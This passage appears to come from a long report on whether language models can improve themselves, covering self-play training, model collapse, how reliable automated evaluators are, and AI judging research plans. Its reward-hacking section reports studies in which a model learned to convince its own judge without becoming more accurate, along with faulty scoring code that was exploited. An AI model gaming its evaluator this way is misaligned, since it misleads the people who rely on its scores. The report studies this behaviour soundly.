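When a model trains on its own output, the new information comes from scoring that output. Suppose a model solves each problem of a certain kind on 1% of its attempts, and a checker can recognise a correct answer. In 100 attempts at one problem, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 attempts at each of 1,000 such problems, the model would produce correct solutions to about 630, and training on them could raise its success rate well above 1%. Before the check, the model had no reliable way to tell these solutions from the wrong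 ones. If its success rate were 0%, there would be no correct solutions to train on.

A model learns the most per attempt from problems of medium difficulty. When it succeeds half the time, each verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries one bit of information. At a success rate of 1%, the average verdict carries only 0.08 bits, because nearly every verdict is the expected "wrong". At 0% or 100%, it carries none. The training loop therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and they must get harder as the model improves.

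*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) names STaR (2022) as one of the first loops of this kind for language models. In STaR, the model wrote out its reasoning for each question and was then trained on the reasoning that led to the right answer. When it failed, it was given the correct answer and tried to write reasoning that led there. People supplied all the questions and correct answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the model as its own grader. The model wrote several responses to a request, scored them and learned to prefer the ones with high scores. Its grading could improve along with its writing, but the model could also train on its own grading mistakes.

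### Puzzles with a computed answer

A loop that depends on human-written problems runs out of useful ones once the model can solve them all. In self-play, the system produces its own challenges. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who won.

Zhao and colleagues gave one language model two roles, a proposer that sets programming puzzles and a solver that attempts them. Their system has no game rules, but it has Python, which can run any program the model writes. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. For example, the program might reverse a list and add up the first two numbers, so that the input [1, 4, 6] gives 10. There are three types of puzzle:

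- The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- It sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. Any input that works is correct, so [3, 7] would do here.
- It sees a few inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python then tests that program on further inputs.

The proposer doesn't have to supply the answer to its own puzzle, because Python computes it. Python also rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

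The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of attempts on which the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer's reward is 0.75 if the solver succeeds on two of eight attempts, 0.25 if it succeeds on six, and zero if it always or never succeeds. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Both roles use the same weights, which are trained on both rewards.

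The "zero" in the name means that people supplied no training problems. The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without one. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The scores below are averages over three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Coding, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
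|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |

All the puzzles were about code, yet mathematics improved more than coding in every case. Some of that gain probably came from ability the models already had but seldom used. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights scored 37.0 in mathematics after its developers' usual post-training, not far below the 39.1 reached through self-play.

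Self-play also compared well with training on human-curated problems, though the comparison depends on the starting model. Self-play starting from the 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen reached an average of 50.4 over both subjects. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, averaged 48.6, but it started from the ordinary version of Qwen. Self-play starting from that version averaged 46.8.

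Bigger models gained more and kept improving for longer. On puzzles like those used in training, the smallest Qwen model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. This is encouraging for a loop that starts from a strong model, but a few hundred steps from one starting point is a short run.

The proposer is the closest thing in this system to an improver, since it sets the puzzles the solver learns from. Training it helped only a little. The ordinary model averaged 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained the solver alone, and 46.8 when they trained both roles. Most of the gain came from practice on checked puzzles, and much less from getting better at setting them.

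### Self-play by majority vote

Python can't check the answers to most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the outside checker with agreement among the model's own answers. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the Solver for giving it.

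If p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward for a question is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree, and 0 when all ten agree. A penalty reduces the reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where three to seven answers agree.

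Majority voting can improve a model without outside help. If 40% of the Solver's answers to a question are right and its errors are scattered, the right answer wins the vote, and training makes it more likely. But if half the answers contain the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake, because it wins the vote and nothing in the loop can distinguish this case from the first.

Over three rounds, the average mathematics scores of four models rose by 2.1 to 7.4 points. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights improved most, from 42.6 to 49.9, and its average on three broader reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2. These three rounds without labels did almost as well as training the same model on a standard set of labelled mathematics problems, which gave an average of 50.6. Unlike in *Absolute Zero*, a good deal of the gain depended on training the Challenger, which sets the problems. With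 an untrained Challenger, the 4-billion-weight model reached only 45.0. The 8-billion-weight model started at 48.6 and reached 52.1 with an untrained Challenger and 53.7 with a trained one.

The improvement didn't last. Huang and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter model for a fourth round and also tried using one set of weights for both roles. They used Gemini, a stronger model, to estimate how many of the majority answers were correct.

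| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One model: score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Every size of model that Huang and colleagues tried eventually declined, though larger models began to decline later. The vote produced more wrong labels as the questions got harder, but these errors don't account for all the evidence. The score of the model with 4 billion weights was still rising in the third round, when more than half of its labels were wrong. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also made the model less varied or amplified its biases.

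It is odd that a model improves at all when trained on labels that are mostly wrong. Perhaps the training mainly taught it to follow one line of reasoning to the end, which helps even when the target is sometimes wrong. In that case, the third round would have taught it little actual mathematics.

Outside benchmarks with known answers revealed the peak. A loop without them would have gone on to the fourth round, and its own measure, agreement with the majority, would not have shown that performance had peaked.

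### Why self-play runs level off

*R-Diverse* (2026) points out that R-Zero's repetition penalty misses two kinds of repetition because it compares only the wording of questions within one batch. The Challenger can repeat questions from earlier rounds, and it can generate questions that test the same skill in different words. For example, a question about trains and a question about taps may share hardly any vocabulary but need the same equation. The problems then look varied while the Solver trains on a narrower and narrower range of skills.

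The problem-setter can also learn to exploit its reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites research that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to this. Under R-Zero's reward, for example, a badly worded question with two possible readings might split the ten answers evenly and earn the maximum reward for difficulty, even though it teaches nothing.

A third cause is reinforcement learning itself. As training makes successful answers more likely, the model tries fewer alternatives and may eventually stop producing unusual attempts that a checker could have rewarded. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) measured this in Absolute Zero using entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. Entropy fell during training, but more slowly when the proposer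 was frozen, probably because the shared weights then received fewer updates.

Giving Absolute Zero the reward that R-Zero uses, which favours problems the solver gets right half the time, lowered final accuracy by about 2%. So choosing problems of the most informative difficulty isn't enough to keep a loop going, even though we might expect it to help, based on the argument from bits.

Adding an outside source of information doesn't guarantee improvement over many rounds either. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer and a solver share a search engine, and the solver learns to answer questions that need several searches, but the system gained little after the second round. Other groups have extended self-play to tool use and open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver.

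### New ability or better aim

When a trained model solves a problem that it used to fail, it may have learned something new or become reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these cases using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

For example, a model might solve each of 100 problems on 5% of attempts, giving it a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of 99%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40, so its pass@1 rises to 54% and its pass@100 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer of the problems than the original model could.

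Yue and colleagues used this test in 2025 and argued that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has. Chae and colleagues applied it to two of the models from Absolute Zero. These self-play models did better than their base models when given a few attempts and worse when given many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues concluded that self-play is also limited by the base model, but preserves its range better than ordinary reinforcement learning does.

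Their formal argument for this is that training can only reward solutions the model produces, so it can't give probability to solutions the base model would never produce. Taken strictly, this excludes very little, because a language model gives almost every possible text some probability. In practice, the limit usually applies to solutions the base model produces too rarely for them to turn up during training.

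That difference matters over many rounds, because rare solutions can become common in stages. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the model gets each step right with a probability of 0.9. Its chance of getting the whole proof right is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about one in 1.4 billion, which is too low for repeated attempts to be practical. But it gets ten-step proofs right 35% of the time, and a checker can pick out the correct ones. If training on these raises the reliability of each step to 0.99, the model gets the 200-step proof right 13% of the time. It can then prove theorems that it would never have proved before, as a self-improvement loop requires, although this could still be called sharpening because the model could already do every step.

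The example assumes that skill on short proofs carries over to long ones. This doesn't always happen in real training, but there is some evidence that it can. In ProRL, a 2025 experiment, Nvidia researchers ran reinforcement learning on a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

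A model solved more competition problems at least once in 32 attempts when trained with the algorithm that POISE discovered than when trained with the common method the search started from. The comparison didn't include the base model, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it suggests that the narrow range of problems a model solves is partly due to particular training methods.

When k is large, pass@k can make a base model look able to solve a problem when it has only guessed the answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. Coding problems are harder to pass by luck.

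Short training runs seem mostly to sharpen what the model can already do, while longer runs on varied tasks can probably go further. Recursive self-improvement depends on whether each round brings new problems within reach. If training only makes the model more reliable on the same problems, gains end at roughly the level the base model reaches with many attempts.

### What happens without selection

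A much stronger objection holds that model collapse is unavoidable, so a model trained on its own output must get worse.

A bell curve illustrates the mechanism. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from it, fit a new curve to them, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. Each fit measures spread around the sample's own average, which slightly underestimates the true spread, so the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs that stay wide pull up this average, and in about half of all runs the variance ends below 13% of the original.

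Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, derives the same factor, 1 − 1/N for samples of size N, for a list of separate outcomes such as words. If a rare word doesn't appear in one generation's sample, its probability becomes zero and it can never return. Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 paper made the problem widely known, reported a similar pattern in language models, where variety shrank quickly and the rarest material disappeared first.

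Drawing larger samples slows the loss, but it doesn't produce improvement. Let Q be the old model's distribution over texts and R the new one's. The expected loss of the new model on the old model's output is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term measures the variety in the old model's output, and the new model can't change it. The second measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. With unlimited samples and perfect training, the new model would therefore be an exact copy of the old one.

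Filtering a model's output changes the target its successor trains on. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time and a checker removes the wrong answers, the successor trains only on correct ones. The formula still holds, but Q is now the filtered output, which is better than the old model's average output. Self-training with a checker therefore pushes the successor toward correct answers, which unfiltered copying does not do, even when both use only synthetic text.

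Real data also prevents collapse in the bell-curve example. If ten of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original curve and 90 from the latest fit, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of heading towards zero. With 50 real numbers, it settles at about 99%. Keeping old data has a similar effect. Zenil explains that the published results on collapse seem to conflict mainly because the procedures differ. Models degrade when each generation's output replaces the previous data, but can remain stable when the output is added to that data.

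Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the introspection threshold, are more pessimistic. They cite work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny fraction of synthetic data triggered collapse, which here means that adding more training data no longer improves the model. This plateau is an obstacle to progress, but it is less serious than steady decay. The result also concerns synthetic data that pollutes a training set, whereas a loop that checks its own output would add only what passed the check.

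### Zenil's proof and its retreat

Zenil made the best-known attempt to turn model collapse into a limit on recursive self-improvement. Zenil's paper treats each generation's training data as a mixture, with a share α from outside the model and the rest from the model itself. Training then fits the successor to a finite sample of the mixture. The first version of the paper claimed to prove that if α shrinks towards zero over the generations, the model must lose variety and drift at random away from the truth. It added that believers in an intelligence explosion imagine systems that need less and less outside help, so α would shrink in the very case they imagine.

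The current version, titled *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, withdraws the claim that a shrinking share of outside examples must cause collapse. The outcome depends on how the corrections add up over the generations. If α is the share of outside examples, each generation multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. When α is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, only 1% of the original error is left after 99 generations. When α shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, half of the error is never removed. With finite samples, each generation's sample must also grow quickly enough for the number of outside examples to keep rising.

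The other weak point was the inference that an autonomous loop must be isolated. A loop with no people in it can still run programs, use a proof checker and carry out experiments. The first version counted outputs "validated by an external verifier" as outside signal, so its theorem never applied to a loop like Absolute Zero. The current version adds that some kinds of signal can't be expressed as a percentage. A proof checker, for example, contributes no training text but can determine which of a million synthetic proofs the model learns from.

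Zenil still has a good argument, though it is now about evaluation. A program that learns chess by self-play is always judged by the same fixed rules. General self-improvement would require better tests as well as better answers. If the system also writes those tests, something has to prevent it from counting agreement with itself as success. Salvaggio has a similar worry about who supplies the signals.

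The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no processing of a set of observations can increase the information they contain about the world. A closed loop may still gain knowledge, because information can be present in the observations and take computation to extract. Zenil gives the example of a single marked position in a long row. With eight positions, the row contains three bits of information about where the mark is. Someone who hasn't looked at any positions has none of that information, and gains two bits on average by looking at four, although the row hasn't changed. Proving theorems is similar, since the axioms already imply the results. But computation can't reveal the outcome of a laboratory experiment if the data don't determine it.

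### Schaul's three conditions

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion about closed systems. Schaul defines a closed system as one that nothing enters or leaves. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but can't affect its learning. The agent therefore has to learn from a stand-in for the observer's goal, such as a reward function, built into the system from the start. Schaul argues that such an agent can master any ability if three conditions hold.

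The first condition is feedback that carries enough information and continues to match what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is right, but it can't correct wrong feedback. The second is coverage, meaning the agent keeps producing data varied enough to include everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't ensure this, since a checker can't reward an attempt the agent never makes. The third is enough computing power and memory. Schaul treats a shortage of these as a temporary problem.

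The self-play results fit this scheme well. R-Zero's majority vote gradually stopped matching the correct answers, which is a failure of feedback, and the repetition that *R-Diverse* describes is a failure of coverage. Absolute Zero gets exact feedback, but only on what short Python programs do.

Schaul's example is a hypothetical system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It contains an agent that writes mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of smaller results. The agent earns a point each time the checker accepts a new proof of a statement in the collection. Over time, the agent could learn to break hard theorems into reusable smaller results, until it had verified enough mathematics to prove the hypothesis.

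Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, but he is more cautious about current methods in other fields. Next-token prediction relies on real text, but it doesn't measure what people want from a model and can't lead beyond its data. Human preferences measure that better, but a closed system can't keep collecting them. A reward model trained on those preferences can sit inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit it. Schaul proposes many narrow "language games", such as a debate or a negotiation, each with its own rules and a score that is easy to define. Something would still have to choose which games are worth playing. He thinks this is easier than judging every answer, because the choice can wait until a game's effects are visible. He leaves open whether an agent could choose well on its own.

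His conclusion is less bold than it first seems, because the first condition, that the agent's feedback always matches the goal, assumes a solution to the hardest part of the problem. The conditions are more useful for finding out why a loop has stopped.

Schaul and Zenil also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Schaul counts his system as closed even though it contains a proof checker, while Zenil would call it externally evaluated because the checker verifies proofs independently of the model. (Chen and colleagues' survey uses "closed loop" in a third sense, which excludes only human review.) Schaul and Zenil both accept that a model can learn from its own output when something independent of the model judges it, but doubt that it can do so for long without that independent judgment.

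### How much outside signal is enough

No one can give a general figure for how much external signal a loop needs. In the bell-curve example, ten real numbers in every hundred preserve most of the variety, and Zenil's mixture can work with a share that shrinks towards zero. But both calculations are about staying close to a known distribution, and a loop meant to surpass its training data has no such distribution.

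One obstacle is that external signals have no common unit. A proof checker's verdict, a page of new human text and the result of a week-long training run can't be added together. The amount of real data is also a poor measure of its value. A large collection of human text may not correct any of the model's errors if the model has already learned its contents. One failed experiment may be more valuable if it overturns an assumption that affects everything else.

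The amount also depends on how well learning carries over from problems with a checker to problems without one. Training on its own Python puzzles made Absolute Zero better at mathematics, which suggests that a little exact feedback can have wide effects. But Chen and colleagues reviewed 340 papers on loops that train a model on its own data or rewards, and found that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere.

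AI research lies somewhere between these cases. A computer can test whether a new training method lowers the loss by running it, so a loop could get that signal without any people, using only computing time. It is much harder to check automatically whether the resulting model has become a better researcher.

Researchers could narrow the uncertainty by running the same self-play loop several times, with an exact checker for 1%, 10% or all of the problems and a majority vote for the rest. They would record the round in which scores on outside tests begin to fall. R-Zero covers the case with no exact checker for small models, whose scores began to fall after one to three rounds.

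## Judging improvements without people

A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that its evaluator rates as better, whether it trains a model or rewrites a harness. The third premise of the bootstrapping argument is that an evaluator can identify real improvements without human help.

### Which signals a loop can trust

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how much a loop can rely on them. The table keeps their order but splits it into more levels.

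| Evaluator | What a pass means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the axioms | The formal statement may not say what people intended |
| Program tests | The program works on the tested cases | Other cases may fail |
| Measured outcome, such as the loss after a training run | The change had this result in this run | The result may be luck, or the measure may miss the goal |
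| Learned reward model | The output resembles outputs that people preferred | Unfamiliar outputs may score well for the wrong reasons |
| Another model as judge | The output looks right to that model | A convincing mistake also looks right |
| The model itself | The output fits what the model already believes | The model may repeat its mistake when it checks |

Reliability generally falls from top to bottom, while the range of tasks that can be judged grows. A model can give an opinion on anything, including essays, which a proof checker can't grade. The order is rough in the middle, since a careful judge can be more reliable than a badly trained reward model.

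The survey finds that the strongest examples of self-improvement also come from the top of the ranking, though it calls this a qualitative pattern and "not a measured law". FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve both used a program to score every candidate. At the bottom of the ranking, the Mirror Loop study had models from three companies criticise their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount that changed from one revision to the next fell by 55%, but it rose again after a single outside check in the third round.

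One reason for the pattern is that a loop tries many candidates and keeps those with high scores, so it can keep candidates that the evaluator overrated as well as real improvements. The survey cites research on reward models in which true quality rises at first and then falls as training pushes the score higher. A sound proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts no false proofs.

Part of the pattern may also reflect what researchers choose to study. Checks on code and mathematics are fast and need few resources, and 65 of the 90 studies in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's collection involve tasks of this kind. The Mirror Loop result is harder to explain this way, because the single check made a difference to the same kind of loop.

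### How a good test can accept mostly useless changes

Suppose a test passes 80% of the changes that help and 5% of those that don't. The results for 1,000 proposed changes would depend heavily on how many of them help, as shown below.

| | 10% of proposals help | 2% of proposals help |
|---|---|---|
| Useful changes accepted | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Useless changes accepted | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
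| Useless share of accepted changes | 36% | 75% |

The test is equally accurate in both columns. As a loop uses up the easy improvements, it moves from the first column towards the second, unless its proposals get better. A stricter test that passed only 0.1% of useless changes would cut the useless share in the second column to about 6%.

Running the original test twice and requiring a change to pass both times would cut the figure to 16%, but only if the test's mistakes are random. A second run would not filter out useless changes that pass every time.

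### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the score's designers did not intend. Some of the earlier examples, such as the STOP programs whose accuracy exceeded 1,000%, came from faulty scoring code. A model can also learn to exploit a judge whose code has no bugs.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on school mathematics problems. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which limited its accuracy to about 21%. It judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and training made the answers it accepted more likely. Zhou checked the answers against known solutions but did not use the results in training.

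The judge accepted 72% of answers before the training and 94% afterwards, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The model had become better at convincing the judge but not at mathematics. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth hardly changed, so the judge's reward was probably the cause. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, so the model had not simply learned to impress the judge with longer answers.

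The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could write out its reasoning, it started at 84% accuracy on a similar set of problems, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Stronger models are therefore safer on problems they can mostly solve. But a self-improvement loop learns little from those problems. It needs harder ones, where there are many more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

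### Judges with the same blind spots

A second opinion from a different model did not solve the problem, because judges from different model families tended to accept the same mistakes. Zhou gave the same answers to judges from the Llama and Gemma families, which had played no part in the training. The Llama judge accepted 48% of wrong answers before the training and 57% afterwards. The Gemma judge's rate rose from 76% to 92%. A panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%.

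Changing the judging procedure worked much better than changing the judge. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was merely prompted to rework the problem. False acceptances stayed at zero when this method was used as the training reward.

The method needs short answers that a program can compare and a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems the model got wrong, because the model had to answer without reasoning. A loop working at the limit of its ability does not have this advantage, and a research proposal has no single correct answer to compare.

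Shared errors can also distort the final evaluation. Suppose the judge inside a loop overrates the improvement by 10 points, and the grader in a later audit shares half of that bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that the audit will then overstate the improvement by 5 points on average, even if it uses new tasks.

Current models don't hack every reward they could. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments for a fixed AI research problem, and audited every run for cheating. The audit found no cheating in the official submissions of four of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. But the auditor was based on Opus 5.5, and people reviewed only the submissions it flagged, so the audit could have missed cheating that the auditor judged acceptable.

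### Reusing the same test

A fair test can also become unreliable when a loop keeps using it. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three causes. The loop picks the best of several candidates, repeats this over many rounds, and designs later candidates in response to earlier results on the same test. Standard statistical corrections deal with the first two causes but not the third, because they assume that the candidates don't depend on the test data.

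Under the REUSE rule, the part of the loop that proposes changes receives no scores or list of failed tasks, only the identity of the accepted candidate, if any. With eight candidates in each round there are nine possible decisions, so two rounds can produce only 81 histories. REUSE divides an overall error limit among all the comparisons that could arise in any history. The number of histories grows quickly with each round, so later changes need stronger evidence.

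For example, suppose a candidate and the current system get different results on 100 tasks, and the candidate wins 60 of them. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads in 100 tosses about 2.8% of the time, so the candidate would pass an ordinary test with a 5% error limit. With the same overall limit and eight candidates, REUSE allows less than 0.2% for each comparison in the first round, so the candidate fails.

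Sun and colleagues tried several rules for accepting changes in a loop where a small language model improved a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round, and reused one test set. They then used 50,000 separate examples to estimate which accepted changes had really helped. These are the results of 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples.

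| Rule | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest scorer if it beats the current system | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Split the error limit evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

Under the worst rule tested, 20.7% of accepted changes were false improvements. REUSE accepted none, yet its final program was no better than the one from the simplest rule. In this experiment, the useful changes more than made up for the useless ones. REUSE's main benefit was more trustworthy evidence, which would matter more if bad changes did more harm or were hard to undo.

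REUSE guarantees only that the score has really improved on tasks like those in the test. If Zhou's lenient judge did the scoring, REUSE could correctly certify a higher score even if the model had only become better at convincing the judge.

### Judging a research direction

Everything so far assumes that someone has already chosen a problem and a way to measure progress. Researchers also have to decide what to work on, which Chen and colleagues divide into thinking of a direction and judging it. Judging a proposed direction is a kind of verification. Thinking of one comes earlier, and even a perfect evaluator would not produce directions to evaluate.

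In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge research plans. From 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference, they selected 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed about whether the methods were sound. They removed the results from each paper, leaving a hypothesis and a plan, and asked twelve models whether the plan could properly test the hypothesis.

On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the weak ones. When instructed to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals but also only 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

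Suppose only 10% of an agent's proposals are sound. Then 88% of the proposals approved under the ordinary prompt would be weak, compared with 83% under the strict prompt. The stricter prompt mostly makes the models approve fewer proposals, and hardly improves their ability to tell good proposals from bad ones.

The reviewers had seen the full papers, including results the models could not see, so Ho and colleagues also asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers called unsound. The models did notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues replaced sound experiments with ones that plainly didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

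### Thinking of a research direction

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined both abilities in six newer models. Each model read recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other AI agents then tried to run all 415 proposals, and three models assessed the results.

The assessors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way, and about 5% of all the experiments opened a new direction. Different models also produced the same ideas. For one paper, all eight runs with the four larger models first proposed the same check of a mathematical argument.

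The models were not clearly good at choosing among their own ideas. A model's top choice was the assessors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but the experiment it had written down first did about as well. Models tended to write down obvious ideas first. When separate models ranked the proposals, they put non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper in first place less often than chance. A loop that relied on such rankings could therefore pass over its most original proposals. Models made all of these judgements, and Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, so the assessors may have undervalued unusual work.

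Models do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and results come back quickly. In TasteVal, the best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model to reach the same scores (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks measured how well the model designed and interpreted experiments, but not how well it chose problems.

### When the goal is out of date

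Suppose a loop works on reducing the compute needed to train a certain kind of image model. Its measurements are accurate, its proposals are varied, and it tests them on fresh data. It cuts the compute by 90%, but meanwhile everyone has stopped using that kind of model, so the work is no longer worth doing even though the score is correct and still rising.

Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in". A loop can detect some other failures by monitoring its output, for example if its answers become less varied. It can't detect frame lock-in this way, because every number it tracks is based on the assumption that the goal is right. A-Evolve-Training, an automated system for training a model, detected when its internal score stopped matching an outside leaderboard, but it did not check whether the leaderboard was still a good target.

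The evidence for frame lock-in is thin, partly because few researchers have looked for it. In one study the survey describes, records of earlier failures helped agents make faster progress on open-ended tasks, but could also stop a capable agent from trying a different approach. The survey also cites a warning that AI scientists may choose problems because they are easy to measure. People make both mistakes too, but human research groups have different interests and often disagree about what matters, so some may leave a stale question early. Many copies of one model, working from the same records, would probably have less of this variety.

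### Making softer tasks checkable

The ranking of evaluators for each task can change, and reliable checks could spread in several ways. One is to improve the evaluator along with the model. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which both the agents and their judges change over time. The system checks each new judge against a fixed set of objective or human labels, which keeps the standard from drifting freely.

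This doesn't solve every problem with shared errors. The evolved proof-writing agent outscored a human-built one when the grading panel included the system's own grader, but without that grader the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08. Many systems also lack the fixed reference. Of the 90 studies in the collection, 14 let a system change its own evaluator or tests, and eight of those reported no outside reference for the changes.

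Mathematics shows how a task can move up the ranking. An expert has to check an ordinary written proof, but a computer can check every step once the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. Chen and colleagues' survey describes work in 2026 on systems that learn both to propose theorems and to prove them. With a sound checker, such a system can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what it should, and the checker doesn't test whether a theorem is important.

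AI research might do something similar by treating judgments about experiments as forecasts. Experiments show whether the forecasts were right, so researchers can use past results to test or train a judge without asking people for their opinions. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models predicted the effects of 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs.

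The best model, Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. Under a simple statistical model, running the idea that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would bring about 70% of the gain from running the best idea, with both gains measured against an average idea. All five models underestimated large effects, so they could still overlook an unusually good idea.

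Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas, which is evidence against the worry about self-judgment. SoundnessBench found strong optimism, but it tested older models and asked for their approval, whereas Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict a number. Models may be better judges when asked for a forecast that an experiment can prove wrong.

Training could improve these forecasts. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, fine-tuned small models on pairs of research ideas to predict which would do better on a benchmark. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses predicted outcomes to help agents decide which experiments are worth the computing time, and cites another system that uses such predictions as rewards for training research agents.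 Those rewards take little computing time, but they again come from a learned model, and an agent could learn to exploit the model's mistakes unless real experiments keep correcting them.

Forecasts are easiest to check when the result comes soon and is a single number. Bansal and colleagues used tasks from past programming competitions, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems because they gave quick feedback. The value of a new research direction may not become clear for years, and a loop gets no results from directions it never tries. The outcome that matters most here, whether a successor is better at making the next improvement, also takes a lot of time and resources to measure, as Srikanth and colleagues found with their ignition test.

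## Language models doing AI research

AI companies already make better models by employing researchers. If language models can do the researchers' work, each model can help build its successor through ordinary research, which creates a self-improvement loop even if no model edits its own weights or harness. For this kind of loop, the first premise holds if models contribute useful work to AI research, and the fourth holds if each new model is a better researcher than the last.

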